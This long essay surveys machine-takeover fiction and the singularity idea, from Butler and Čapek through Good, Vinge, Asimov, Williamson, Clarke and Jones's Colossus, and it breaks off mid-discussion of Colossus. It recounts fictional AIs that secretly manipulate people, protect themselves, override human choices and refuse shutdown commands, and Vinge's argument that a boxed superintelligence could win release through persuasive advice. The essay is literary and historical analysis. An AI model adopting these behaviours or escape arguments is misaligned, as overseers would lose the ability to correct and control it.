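# Machine takeover in science fiction before and after the singularity idea

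## What a machine-takeover story is and what the singularity idea says

In a machine takeover, humanity loses control of its future to machines it has made. This can happen by force, when machines defeat their makers; by replacement, when machines crowd out the human species; or by consent, when people hand over the running of the world and cannot or will not take it back. Writers have used the theme since the nineteenth century, and most people now know it from the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films. Takeover fiction is any story, novel, play, film or game about such an event.

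HAL 9000, the shipboard computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), murders members of its crew, but the film is not a takeover story under this definition because the rest of humanity still decides its own affairs. A story about a dictator with an army of robots doesn't count either, since a person still gives the orders. A takeover does not have to be violent. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four supercomputers manage the world's economy and nobody goes to war with them, but the story counts because people no longer decide their own affairs. Many stories are hard to classify because they show a society that leaves nearly all its work to machines without making clear whether people could still switch them off.

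Three plots recur in machine-takeover stories. In a revolt story, machines made to serve rise against their makers, as the artificial workers do in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". In a succession story, machines replace people as one species replaces another. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), machines come to design their own offspring, and humanity dies out. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes this as a takeover that Wright presents as the next stage of evolution. In a guardian story, machines rule people in order to protect them, as Asimov's economic computers do. A work can combine these plots. *R.U.R.* begins as a revolt and ends with the human race nearly extinct.

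The plots only loosely match the fears that scholars have found in writing about AI. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, a 2019 survey of 300 fictional and nonfictional works, groups these hopes and fears into four pairs. "Uprising", the fear that AI will turn against people, is the same as the revolt story. "Obsolescence", the fear of becoming redundant, is close to succession, but the survey pairs it with the hope of a life free of work, so it may mean only losing a job. None of the four fears fits the guardian story well, because a guardian gives people much of what they hoped for but takes away their control.

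### The intelligence explosion

None of these plots needs a machine much cleverer than its makers, since rebellious workers can win by numbers alone. The idea that machines might quickly become far cleverer than people has a separate history, which usually begins with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper by the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good also has a link to HAL, because Kubrick consulted him about computers, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

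Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than any that human engineers could build, and better than itself. Each new machine would then design a better successor. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

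The weak point of the argument is the assumption that self-improvement will keep repeating. A machine that designs better than people do may not improve on itself by a useful margin every time, because each gain may be harder to get than the one before, and progress would then level off. Good (1962) described an earlier version of the argument, in which people teach a machine how it is constructed and ask it for a better design, and remarked that it was not easy to see where the saturation point would be. So the argument makes runaway improvement plausible without showing how far it would go.

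Good was also unsure at first whether the explosion would be welcome. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he thought it could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. The 1965 paper opens much more hopefully, stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good thought someone would probably build one within the twentieth century, but no one did.

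### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematician and novelist. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* records that he taught at San Diego State University until 2000, published his first story in 1965, and shared the 1993 Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes, for the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. His obituary in the trade magazine Locus, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), credits him with introducing the concept of the technological singularity.

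The word comes from mathematics, where, as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains, a singularity is a point at which a graphed equation runs off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. The mathematician John von Neumann had already applied it to human history, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. He used it for a point that ever faster technological progress seemed to be approaching, beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, by his own account in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, and he put the idea into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Vinge thought von Neumann's singularity would come from technological progress in general, and his own from the creation of something smarter than a human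 being. The science fiction writer Damien Broderick (2012) complains that Good and von Neumann often get the credit instead of Vinge.

The full statement came in a talk at the VISION-21 Symposium, which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." By superhuman intelligence he meant a mind that far exceeds any human's. He argued that once such minds drive progress, it will speed up and may include creating still greater minds, until events reach the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

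Vinge saw four routes to it:

- Computers might "wake up" with more than human intelligence.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on its steady improvement over the preceding decades. He knew that such forecasts had a poor record. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. So Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

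Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants estimated that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed. In that case, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever wake up.

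The intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design better machines. The singularity is a moment in history after which human ways of predicting the future stop working. People often treat the two as the same thing, and the philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that the explosion is now often called the singularity. An explosion is one way to reach that moment, but a network that woke up would also lead to it, even if nobody had set out to design such a network.

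Good and Vinge also disagreed about control. Good thought the machine could remain a tool if it was docile. Vinge replied that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees, and he rejected each way of keeping control. Governments might ban the technology, but he thought its economic and military advantages were so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. Engineers might lock the machine away and use only its answers. Vinge compared this to shutting a person in a house, guarded by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Engineers might also build rules into the machine's mind, but he argued that rules strict enough to work would make it less able than machines without them, and competition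 would favour the dangerous ones. Unlike the argument about the locked house, the arguments against bans and built-in rules rest on rivalry between people, so they weaken if the rivals can agree and check on each other.

The prisoner in the house has a human mind that runs very fast, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence dealt with the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow the singularity.

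A singularity does not always involve a machine takeover. Vinge feared human extinction, and he suspected there were worse outcomes, in which beings of roughly human intelligence survive as components of larger minds. But in the best case he could imagine, closer links between people and computers would let humans become their own successors, with no takeover by machines. A takeover can also happen without a singularity, as it does with Čapek's robots.

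### The fiction that Vinge cited

Vinge built his case partly out of science fiction, and his notes name the stories. The text exists in slightly different versions. The one with the fullest notes, Vinge (1993), *The Singularity*, has 32 numbered sources. The copy on Vinge's university site has 30 and does not list Asimov's "Runaround", although it mentions Asimov's Laws. A magazine version, Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*, leaves out the numbered fiction, along with the passages on Asimov and *Dune*. The full list has ten works of fiction:

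| Work | First published | What Vinge cites it for |
|---|---|---|
| Olaf Stapledon, *Star Maker* | 1937 | Writers could once set such futures millions of years away |
| Isaac Asimov, "Runaround" | 1942 | Rules built into a machine's mind |
| Poul Anderson, "Kings Who Die" | 1962 | Direct links between brain and computer |
| Frank Herbert, *Dune* | 1965 | Laws against building thinking machines |
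| Hannes Alfvén, *The Tale of the Big Computer* | 1966 | Growing recognition of the coming upheaval |
| Vernor Vinge, "Bookworm, Run!" | 1966 | The same recognition, and brain-to-computer links |
| Larry Niven, "The Ethics of Madness" | 1967 | An undying mind that stops growing and repeats itself |
| Vernor Vinge, "True Names" | 1981 | An artificial being that is literally slow |
| Greg Bear, "Blood Music" | 1983 | Enormous change within hours |
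| Michael Swanwick, *Vacuum Flowers* | 1986–87 | A waking Internet as a nightmare |

This list covers precursors to one idea and is a poor history of machine takeover. It omits Čapek and the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, whose *Erewhon* (1872) contains an early prophecy that machines would gain the upper hand. Butler appears only indirectly, through *Dune*. According to SF Encyclopedia, the novel's "Butlerian Jihad", a past revolt against thinking machines, alludes to him. The change at the centre of "Blood Music" is biological rather than computational. A reader relying only on Vinge's notes would conclude that the theme began with Stapledon in the 1930s, and would miss most of the revolt stories.

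### Two disputes

Good found it curious that people so rarely made his point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. People still disagree about how seriously to take it, and in what sense.

One dispute is whether the singularity idea changed these stories. Vinge believed that the prospect of superhuman machines had changed what a science fiction writer could do, and that an "opaque wall" now stood across the future. Others think the singularity is an old story retold. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be swept up to heaven at the end of days. Two properties of a story help to test these views. Rapidity is how quickly humans lose control after the machine arrives. Unintelligibility is how little the people in the story, and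 its readers, can understand what the machine wants or does. If Vinge is right, both should be much higher in stories influenced by his idea than in older ones.

The other dispute is about how these stories affect their audience. Few people have read Good or Vinge, but many have seen a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity. Some critics hold that such films teach the public to fear the wrong things, or to dismiss the whole subject as fantasy. Defenders reply that fiction gave people a way to think about losing control to machines long before any machine was worth worrying about. Both claims are about the public perception of AI risk, meaning what non-specialists believe and feel about the dangers of AI, and researchers can test them with surveys, interviews and experiments.

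## Machines that replace or overthrow people: stories from 1863 to the 1930s

Before there were computers, writers had to explain how a steam engine or an artificial workman could defeat the people who built it. Their explanations relied less on machine intelligence than a modern reader might expect, and more on human habits, such as using whatever is useful and buying whatever is cheap.

### Dependence: Samuel Butler

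Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was an English writer who lived in New Zealand for about five years as a young man and read Charles Darwin's recently published *On the Origin of Species* there. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler asked what kind of creature would succeed people as rulers of the earth, and answered that it would be the machines people were already building.

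Butler began by noting that machines had advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, while animals and plants had barely changed. Darwin had explained the development of species by natural selection, in which the creatures best suited to their surroundings survive and breed. Butler argued that machines develop according to their usefulness to people, who keep and improve the ones that serve them well and abandon the rest. His example was the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. If everyone came to use watches, clocks would die out as the great reptiles had.

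Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He thought people would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people, and would probably live better than in their present "wild state". But people also needed machines, and every day more people spent their lives tending them. Butler thought it was only a question of time before machines held "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

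He therefore called for war to the death and the immediate destruction of every machine. He took any objection that this was impossible as proof that people were already slaves and had accepted their slavery.

That last argument allows no reply, which is a reason to distrust it. People can be unable to give something up without being ruled by it. Farmers breed wheat, feed it and would starve without it, yet few would call it their master. To argue that dependence would become rule, Butler needed machines with something like aims of their own. In the letter he only predicted that the "self-regulating, self-acting power" people were building into machines would one day do for machines what intellect does for humans.

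In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a hidden country that has given up all complicated machinery. A scholar there gives him the "Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the country to do so. Its imaginary author begins by arguing that anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have thought that consciousness could never arise there. Since it did arise, nobody can rule out some further kind of mind, as different from an animal's as an animal's is from a plant's.

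The treatise then argues that mind and mechanism may not be distinct. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots straight towards the light, which looks like cunning. If the potato is only a mechanism, human thought may be one too, and if it isn't, a steam engine may also have some trace of consciousness. Either way, conscious machines could descend from the ones that already exist. The treatise answers the objection that machines cannot breed by arguing that they already make other machines. They need human help, but red clover needs bees, and nobody denies that clover reproduces.

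One passage in *Erewhon*'s chapter on the "Book of the Machines" bears directly on the later singularity idea. The treatise's author declines to describe the coming kind of mind, because it would be "so foreign to man that his experience can give him no help". Butler expressed the idea of an unintelligible machine mind 121 years before Vinge's talk, but he made little use of it. The machines in the rest of the treatise have familiar wants, chiefly fuel, repairs and offspring.

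In the other passage, the author writes that he fears no existing machine, but does fear "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He means rapid by the standards of geological time. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and may exist for another twenty million, and he points out how far machines have advanced in the last thousand. In the 1863 letter, people become the inferior race only "in the course of ages". In the novel's treatise, the change is also too gradual to provoke a fight, since at no single moment will people feel that they have lost anything worth fighting for. Its author therefore wants to destroy the advanced machines while they are still harmless.

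In *Erewhon*, a second Erewhonian author replies that machines are extra limbs kept outside the body, and he calls man a "machinate mammal". A man digging with a spade has a longer forearm, and a better machine makes a more capable person, so there is no rival race to fear. This argument works for spades and even for steam engines, but it fails for a machine with purposes of its own, because its owner would no longer control it as he controls a limb. The two Erewhonians therefore disagree about whether machines will ever have purposes of their own.

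The Erewhonians sided with the first author and destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years, a limit they settled on after a long quarrel over whether to spare a type of laundry mangle. A civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" then reportedly killed half the population. The anti-machinists won with the help of newly invented weapons, so the people in Butler's story prevent the takeover only by relying on machines one last time.

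How seriously Butler meant all this is uncertain. Reviewers thought he was ridiculing Darwin. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied it, professed the deepest admiration for Darwin, and described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book that he would not name. In his 1901 preface he traced part of the machine chapters to a second newspaper article, which instead treated machines as limbs. That view led him to a theory of life that he still considered sound. Although Butler is often remembered as the first prophet of machine takeover, he seems to have put more trust in the view of machines as limbs.

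The British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing later repeated Butler's ironic warning in earnest. In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way that Butler mentions in *Erewhon*.

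Butler's machines gain control because people cannot do without them, and they do so too gradually for anyone to notice, whereas in Turing's version they gain it by thinking better than people, soon after they start to think. In another talk that year, Turing said that if machines ever did surpass people, it would almost certainly happen within the next thousand years. He also considered switching off the power at strategic moments as a safeguard, but thought that people would feel greatly humbled even if it worked. Turing liked to joke in public, and scholars still disagree about how much of this he meant as satire.

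### Cheap labour: Karel Čapek

Butler's machines never attack anyone. The Czech writer Karel Čapek made the violent version of the story famous with his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which reached English-speaking audiences in a stage version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair (1923). The play is set in the island factory that makes the world's robots.

Čapek's robots are made of artificial living matter, not metal. In the play's backstory, a scientist called Rossum discovers in 1932 a substance that behaves like living matter but has a different chemistry. He wants to make real human beings to prove that God is unnecessary. His best attempt takes ten years to build and lives for three days. His successor, an engineer known as young Rossum, sees a commercial product instead and leaves out everything that does not help a robot work. The factory mixes the paste for a thousand robots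 at a time in a kneading trough and spins their nerves and veins in a mill. They look human, learn quickly and last about twenty years. They have no wishes, feel almost no pain and do not fear death.

People buy the robots because they are cheap. A robot costs 150 dollars with its clothes, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and does the work of two and a half men for less than a cent an hour. Busman, the business manager, explains that any factory that doesn't buy robots will go out of business. Harry Domin, the general manager, believes that within ten years goods will be almost free, poverty will end, and people will live only to perfect themselves. When Alquist, the head of building, points out that every worker in the world will be unemployed, Domin agrees and counts it as a benefit.

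Ten years pass between the first act and the second. In that time workers in America smash the robots that have taken their jobs, and the authorities arm other robots to stop them. Governments then discover that robots make good soldiers, and wars multiply. Newspapers report that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians and that another week has passed without a single human birth. Dr. Gall, the factory's chief physiologist, can only suggest that births have stopped because people have become superfluous. Universities petition the company to make fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering. Gall says nobody dares to demand a complete stop because the public would stone anyone who did.

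The revolt begins with Helena Glory's attempt to help the robots. She comes to the island to free them and stays to marry Domin. She persuades Gall to make some of the robots more human, hoping that they and people will then understand each other. For three years he secretly alters their "irritability", meaning how strongly they react to things. One of these robots, Radius, works in the factory's library and has read everything in it. He refuses to obey orders and announces that he wants to be master over people. By then robots have formed an organisation at the French port of Havre and seized weapons, telegraphs, railways and ships. Their manifesto commands robots everywhere to kill all human beings and then go back to work.

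As the robots surround the house, the managers argue about the cause. Gall blames himself because the robots he altered know they are superior and hate people for it. Busman disagrees. Gall changed only a few hundred robots, about one in every million, and Busman thinks their total numbers would have led to a revolt sooner or later. He adds that the managers never really controlled those numbers, because production followed demand. Alquist blames everyone for putting profit and progress first.

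Čapek does not say which explanation is right, and they are largely compatible. Gall's robots had a motive to revolt and could lead the others, and decades of orders had produced enough robots to outnumber people a thousand to one. Busman's explanation is the closest to Butler's, since each purchase made sense to the buyer but together they were dangerous. Unlike Butler's harmless engines, though, the robots had learned to use guns from their owners.

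In Karel Čapek's R.U.R., the open fighting is very short. On the morning of the second act, the managers have had no letters for a week. Then the mail boat docks at exactly 11.30, on schedule. They take this as proof that humans are still in control and drink to their deliverance. But robots can keep a timetable too, and the boat carries only bales of their manifesto. By the afternoon the robots have stormed the house and killed everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. A year later, robot expeditions have searched the whole world without finding another human being.

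The managers had expected to win, but their plans fail. Domin had ordered a gunboat for their escape, but the robots board it first. He also planned to open a factory in every country and make robots of different colours and languages that would hate one another and so never unite, but the revolt comes first. The managers' best bargaining tool is old Rossum's manuscript, the only record of how to make a robot. Robots wear out and cannot have children, so without the formula they will disappear within about twenty years. The managers vote to trade it for their lives, but then learn that Helena burned it that morning, hoping to end production so that people would have children again. Busman then runs out to buy off the robots with half a billion in cash, touches the fence that his colleagues have electrified, and dies.

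Burning the formula dooms the robots as well. In the epilogue, eight million of them have died within a year, and the survivors beg Alquist to rediscover it, but he is a builder and cannot. He notices that two of the later robots, Primus and a girl Gall named after Helena, laugh, weep and offer to die for each other. He calls them Adam and Eve and lets them go, so although the human species is ending, something very like it may begin again.

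Many critics concentrated on the robots. George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play in London, and Čapek answered his commentators in *The Saturday Review*. According to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a page on the play hosted by Seton Hill University, he replied that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots". He also called the work a comedy partly of science and partly of truth, in which characters who contradict one another are each right. Domin is right that machines free people from drudgery, and Alquist is right that they corrupt them. On this reading, the catastrophe follows from several decent or at least reasonable aims pursued at once. Later critics have also read the robots as an exploited class, a reading that became important when people began to argue about what robot stories teach.

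### Faster evolution: the pulp magazines

Butler's evolutionary argument reappeared in the pulps, the cheap fiction magazines that published much of the science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s. "Automata", by the English writer S. Fowler Wright, was published in *Weird Tales* in 1929. Butler thought machines would depend on people to reproduce for a very long time. Wright's machines come to reproduce on their own and then no longer need people. Humanity fades out over generations without a war. The story has no villain or rebel leader like Radius in *R.U.R.*, and its characters have no chance to negotiate or burn a formula.

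*The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) made the process much faster. John W. Campbell was 22 when *Amazing Stories* published it in its August 1932 issue, and he later became the most influential editor in American science fiction. The narrator is a machine, the last of its type, recalling events of the twenty-sixth century. By then machines think and act independently and do all the work. They are content to serve, but people have little left to do. The human population has fallen from close to ten billion in 2100 to about two million by 2500.

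Then a fleet of a hundred huge ships arrives from another star. The defenders' weapons fail, and machines and a few human scientists search together for better ones. One newly built science machine soon works out how the enemy's force-screen operates, while others hunt for a new source of energy. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* recounts how the machines evolve enough in a single night to out-engineer the invaders. A human scientist explains that a machine can "change far more swiftly than life". Living things take thousands of years to evolve each step, while a machine can build its successor as soon as it has thought of an improvement. The last people die before the work is finished. The final product, a golden sphere of force, defeats the enemy fleet in space, and the machines inherit the solar system.

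"The Last Evolution" comes close to Good's intelligence explosion, 33 years before the paper that named it. Even the narrator belongs to an outdated type that its own creations have surpassed. The Variety SF blog post *John W Campbell, Jr's "The Last Evolution"* (2009) files the story under "singularity".

Campbell differs from Good on a point central to Good's argument. Campbell's machines can already improve themselves, yet they go on serving people until an attack gives them a reason to hurry. If Campbell is right, this ability does not produce an explosion unless the machines also have a reason to want one. The opposite view is that any machine with a difficult goal already has such a reason, because a better design would help it reach the goal.

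Campbell also separates the docility of machines from the safety of people, two things Good linked. His machines stay loyal and fight on humanity's side, yet humanity still dies out. An invasion unrelated to the machines is part of the cause. But the population had already shrunk by more than 99.9 per cent over four centuries of comfort and was heading for extinction, much as Čapek's childless humans were before the fighting began.

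### Causes that readers can follow

Readers could understand why people lose in these stories without a theory of superhuman minds. Butler's readers had seen stokers feeding boilers, and Čapek's had seen factories replace craftsmen and governments buy new weapons because their neighbours had them. When the machines have motives, those motives are human. Čapek's robot Radius wants to give orders instead of taking them, and when Alquist asks why the robots destroyed mankind, Radius tells him to read history.

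The change is also mostly slow. It takes ages in Butler and generations in Wright. In *R.U.R.* the killing seems to take weeks or months, but by Gall's count people have been competing with robots for thirty years before it starts, and somebody could have stopped production many times in those years. Campbell's night of evolution is the exception, since nobody could have stepped in between one machine and the next. Even there, a machine tells the reader afterwards in plain English what happened.

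## Machines that guard or fight for people: stories from 1942 to 1984

Čapek's robots overthrew people because factories had made so many robots. From the 1940s on, as the first electronic computers appeared, writers more often imagined one great machine, or a few linked ones, in charge of something everybody depends on. People put the machine in charge, and in most of these stories it ends human control by doing the job they gave it.

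### Asimov's laws and the Machines

The change began with an attempt to make robots safe. Isaac Asimov, who published his first robot stories while studying chemistry in New York, disliked plots in which the creature turns on its maker. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on robot stories, he put this fear down to ignorance and superstition, with some help from the self-interest of the rich and powerful. His own robots come with safeguards, as other dangerous tools do, and in "Runaround" (1942) he stated these as the Three Laws of Robotics:

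1. A robot may not hurt a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the other laws.

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which their station needs as protection from the sun. One of them gives the order casually, so the Second Law pulls on Speedy only weakly. Speedy is expensive, so its builders have strengthened its Third Law. The selenium pool turns out to be dangerous for robots, and at a certain distance from it the two laws balance, so Speedy circles the pool as if drunk. One of the engineers, Powell, walks out into the deadly sunlight so that the First Law, which outweighs the others, will make Speedy rescue him. The laws work like forces of different strengths, so a robot can follow all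 three and still do something that nobody wanted or foresaw.

Asimov (1950) applied the same laws to the whole world in *I, Robot*. The collection's last story, "The Evitable Conflict", is set in 2052, when each of the earth's four regions has a Machine, a vast calculating robot that tells producers what to make and where. Unemployment, famine and war have disappeared. The Machines have no obvious means of forcing anyone to obey, and people follow their directions because the directions work. The regional leaders hardly think of themselves as ruled. The head of the Eastern Region cheerfully calls his post largely a sinecure, while his colleague in the Tropics thinks of the Machine as a labour-saving device that people could do without.

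Small mistakes worry Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator. World Steel has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is failing. Byerley asks the research director of the company that builds the Machines to check them, and the director replies that no human being could. A team of mathematicians had spent years designing an artificial brain that could do certain calculations. They used it to calculate a more complicated brain, used that one to calculate the next, and reached the Machines after ten steps. Good described a similar process fifteen years later, but Asimov's process stops. People start every step, and the Machines are beyond human checking only in their own field, the analysis of huge amounts of data.

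Byerley asks the Machine about the steel problem, and it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." He then looks for a human cause. Someone might have supplied false figures, but a Machine rejects any figure that doesn't fit the rest, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. He therefore suspects that people are disobeying the Machines. The people behind the failed projects belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and Byerley plans to outlaw it, even at some cost to civil liberties.

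Susan Calvin, an elderly robot psychologist, tells him the plan will fail. When an executive departs from a Machine's directions, the Machine records it, predicts how far he will depart next time, and adjusts its answer so that his disobedience produces the right result. Calvin thinks the mistakes were deliberate, and that each one led to an opponent of the Machines losing his position. Because the Machines work for everyone at once, they apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. Nothing would harm humanity more than losing them, so they protect themselves first. They do this gently, as when a competitor drives the owner of an iodine plant out of business and he takes a lesser job there.

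Byerley is appalled that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, since climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood had always decided matters. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people can study the causes of droughts and slumps, and have slowly learned to forecast and soften both. Calvin thinks the Machines keep their reasons secret because the truth might hurt human pride. Their secrecy prevents people from learning to manage without them. She cannot say where the Machines are heading, though it could be toward a pastoral world with fewer people or a society of strict castes. Her explanation is a guess based on long experience, and only the Machines could confirm it.

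### Williamson's humanoids

Jack Williamson had already imagined a much harsher result of a very similar instruction. His novelette "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, edited by John W. Campbell, who had written "The Last Evolution" and also published Asimov's robot stories. Williamson's humanoids are small, black, graceful robots. Each wears a yellow plate with the words "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", which they call the Prime Directive. A single brain on the planet Wing IV controls them all.

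Underhill, the main character, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. One afternoon he finds that the humanoids have opened a showroom there, in a building that did not exist the week before. They take over through business, offering every household a free trial and asking customers to sign over their property in exchange for service. The next day one of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he need not work any more. The bank, where the humanoids have made a large deposit, refuses Underhill another loan. The trucking firm that delivers his next batch of androids has already signed itself over to them. Driving home in a rage, he runs a red light, and the humanoid that stops him explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings. It says that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that police will be unnecessary once everyone is under complete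 supervision.

The directive tells the humanoids to obey people as well as guard them, but almost everything people want to do carries some risk, and the humanoids put guarding first. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* says that anything dangerous, exciting or new is "utterly forbidden" under their care. The humanoids cannot injure a person except to prevent a greater injury to somebody else, an exception much like the one Calvin grants the Machines. But they do not count brain surgery on someone who remains unhappy as an injury, because the patient is content afterwards.

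Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, is the humanoids' inventor. His discovery of a new physical force had led to a war that destroyed his planet, and in his grief he designed machines that no human being could misuse, which also meant that no one could correct them. He has been running from them for nearly fifty years. He and Underhill build a device to reach the central brain, 109 light years away, but it has no effect. The humanoids then operate on Sledge. According to Writing Atlas's plot summary of *With Folded Hands*, they tell Underhill that a brain tumour had made the old man believe he was their creator. Underhill assures the humanoid driving him home that he is perfectly happy, so that it will not operate on him.

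The machines in this story politely explain what they want to everyone they meet. Better wording might not have been enough to prevent Sledge's mistake, since any wording might have had some flaw. He could have repaired this one if he had left himself a way to change the instructions, but his safeguard against misuse made the mistake permanent.

Williamson wrote the story just after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when he feared that well-meant inventions might prove disastrous. In a 1991 interview he also traced its emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated ranch in Mexico. His mother, terrified of the surroundings, had kept him in his crib too long, and he felt trapped by people he could not hate because he loved them. At Campbell's urging, he gave the novel-length version, *The Humanoids* (1949), a different ending, in which people turn mental powers against the machines.

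### Giving the work away, and forbidding it

People in *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) give up control gradually, without signing a form as Underhill's neighbours must. The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who won a Nobel Prize four years later, published the book under the pen-name Olof Johannesson. He wrote it as a history of computing from a distant future that computers run, with a narrator who may be a computer too. People hand over one kind of work after another, and finally government, because computers do each job better. Then the system breaks down, and a large part of humanity dies because society has forgotten how to function without it.

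Butler had said that people were already too dependent on machines to give them up, and Alfvén imagined what would happen if the machines suddenly stopped. Unlike the Erewhonians, his survivors go back to computers, and the narrator cheerfully describes the result as progress. No computer in the book disobeys an order or seizes anything. The book is a satire, and much of its humour comes from describing the loss of human self-government as a series of sensible administrative reforms.

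Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set thousands of years after people took the opposite course and destroyed all computers and thinking machines in a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad. A religious commandment still forbids anyone to make a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". The empire that followed trains people to do what computers once did. Specialists called Mentats do complex calculations in their heads, and spaceship pilots rely on a drug that lets them see a safe path ahead. Vinge objected that bans only give an advantage to whoever breaks them, but this objection is weaker in Herbert's setting because nearly everyone shares the religion that supports the ban.

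Herbert was less clear about what the crusaders were rebelling against. Early in the novel an old woman from a powerful religious order tells the young hero that people once gave their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only allowed other people with machines to enslave them. On her account the masters were human, so the Jihad was not a response to a machine takeover. The familiar version, in which the last free humans fight an empire of thinking machines, comes from *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), a prequel by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson.

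### Networks and missiles

Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", which *Playboy* published in 1964, has a machine whose only orders are to connect telephone calls. Satellites have joined the world's telephone systems into one, and on a day in 1975 every telephone on earth rings at the same time. A group of engineers works out that the network has woken up, because the switches in telephone exchanges behave somewhat like the nerve cells in a brain and enough of them are now linked together. The ringing was the network's equivalent of a newborn's cry. The network starts to interfere with other systems, including military ones, and when the engineers decide to shut down the satellites, the satellites no longer respond to commands from the ground.

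Vinge later listed a network waking up among his routes to the singularity. Clarke's engineers reason mainly from the number of connections, which is a weak argument. Evolution structured a brain's connections to keep an animal alive, and nobody had designed telephone exchanges for anything comparable. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has nonetheless named Clarke's story among his inspirations.

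Nuclear weapons gave writers a simpler way to make one machine dangerous to everybody. D. F. Jones, a British novelist who had been a Royal Navy commander, used them in *Colossus* (1966), set in the 1990s. The president of the United States of North America puts a computer called Colossus in sole charge of the country's nuclear missiles, with orders to defend the country. Its builders have made it impregnable because they believe a machine that has no emotions and that nobody can interfere with will keep the peace better than a person. Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, sees the request as part of the computer's defence mission, and both governments agree.

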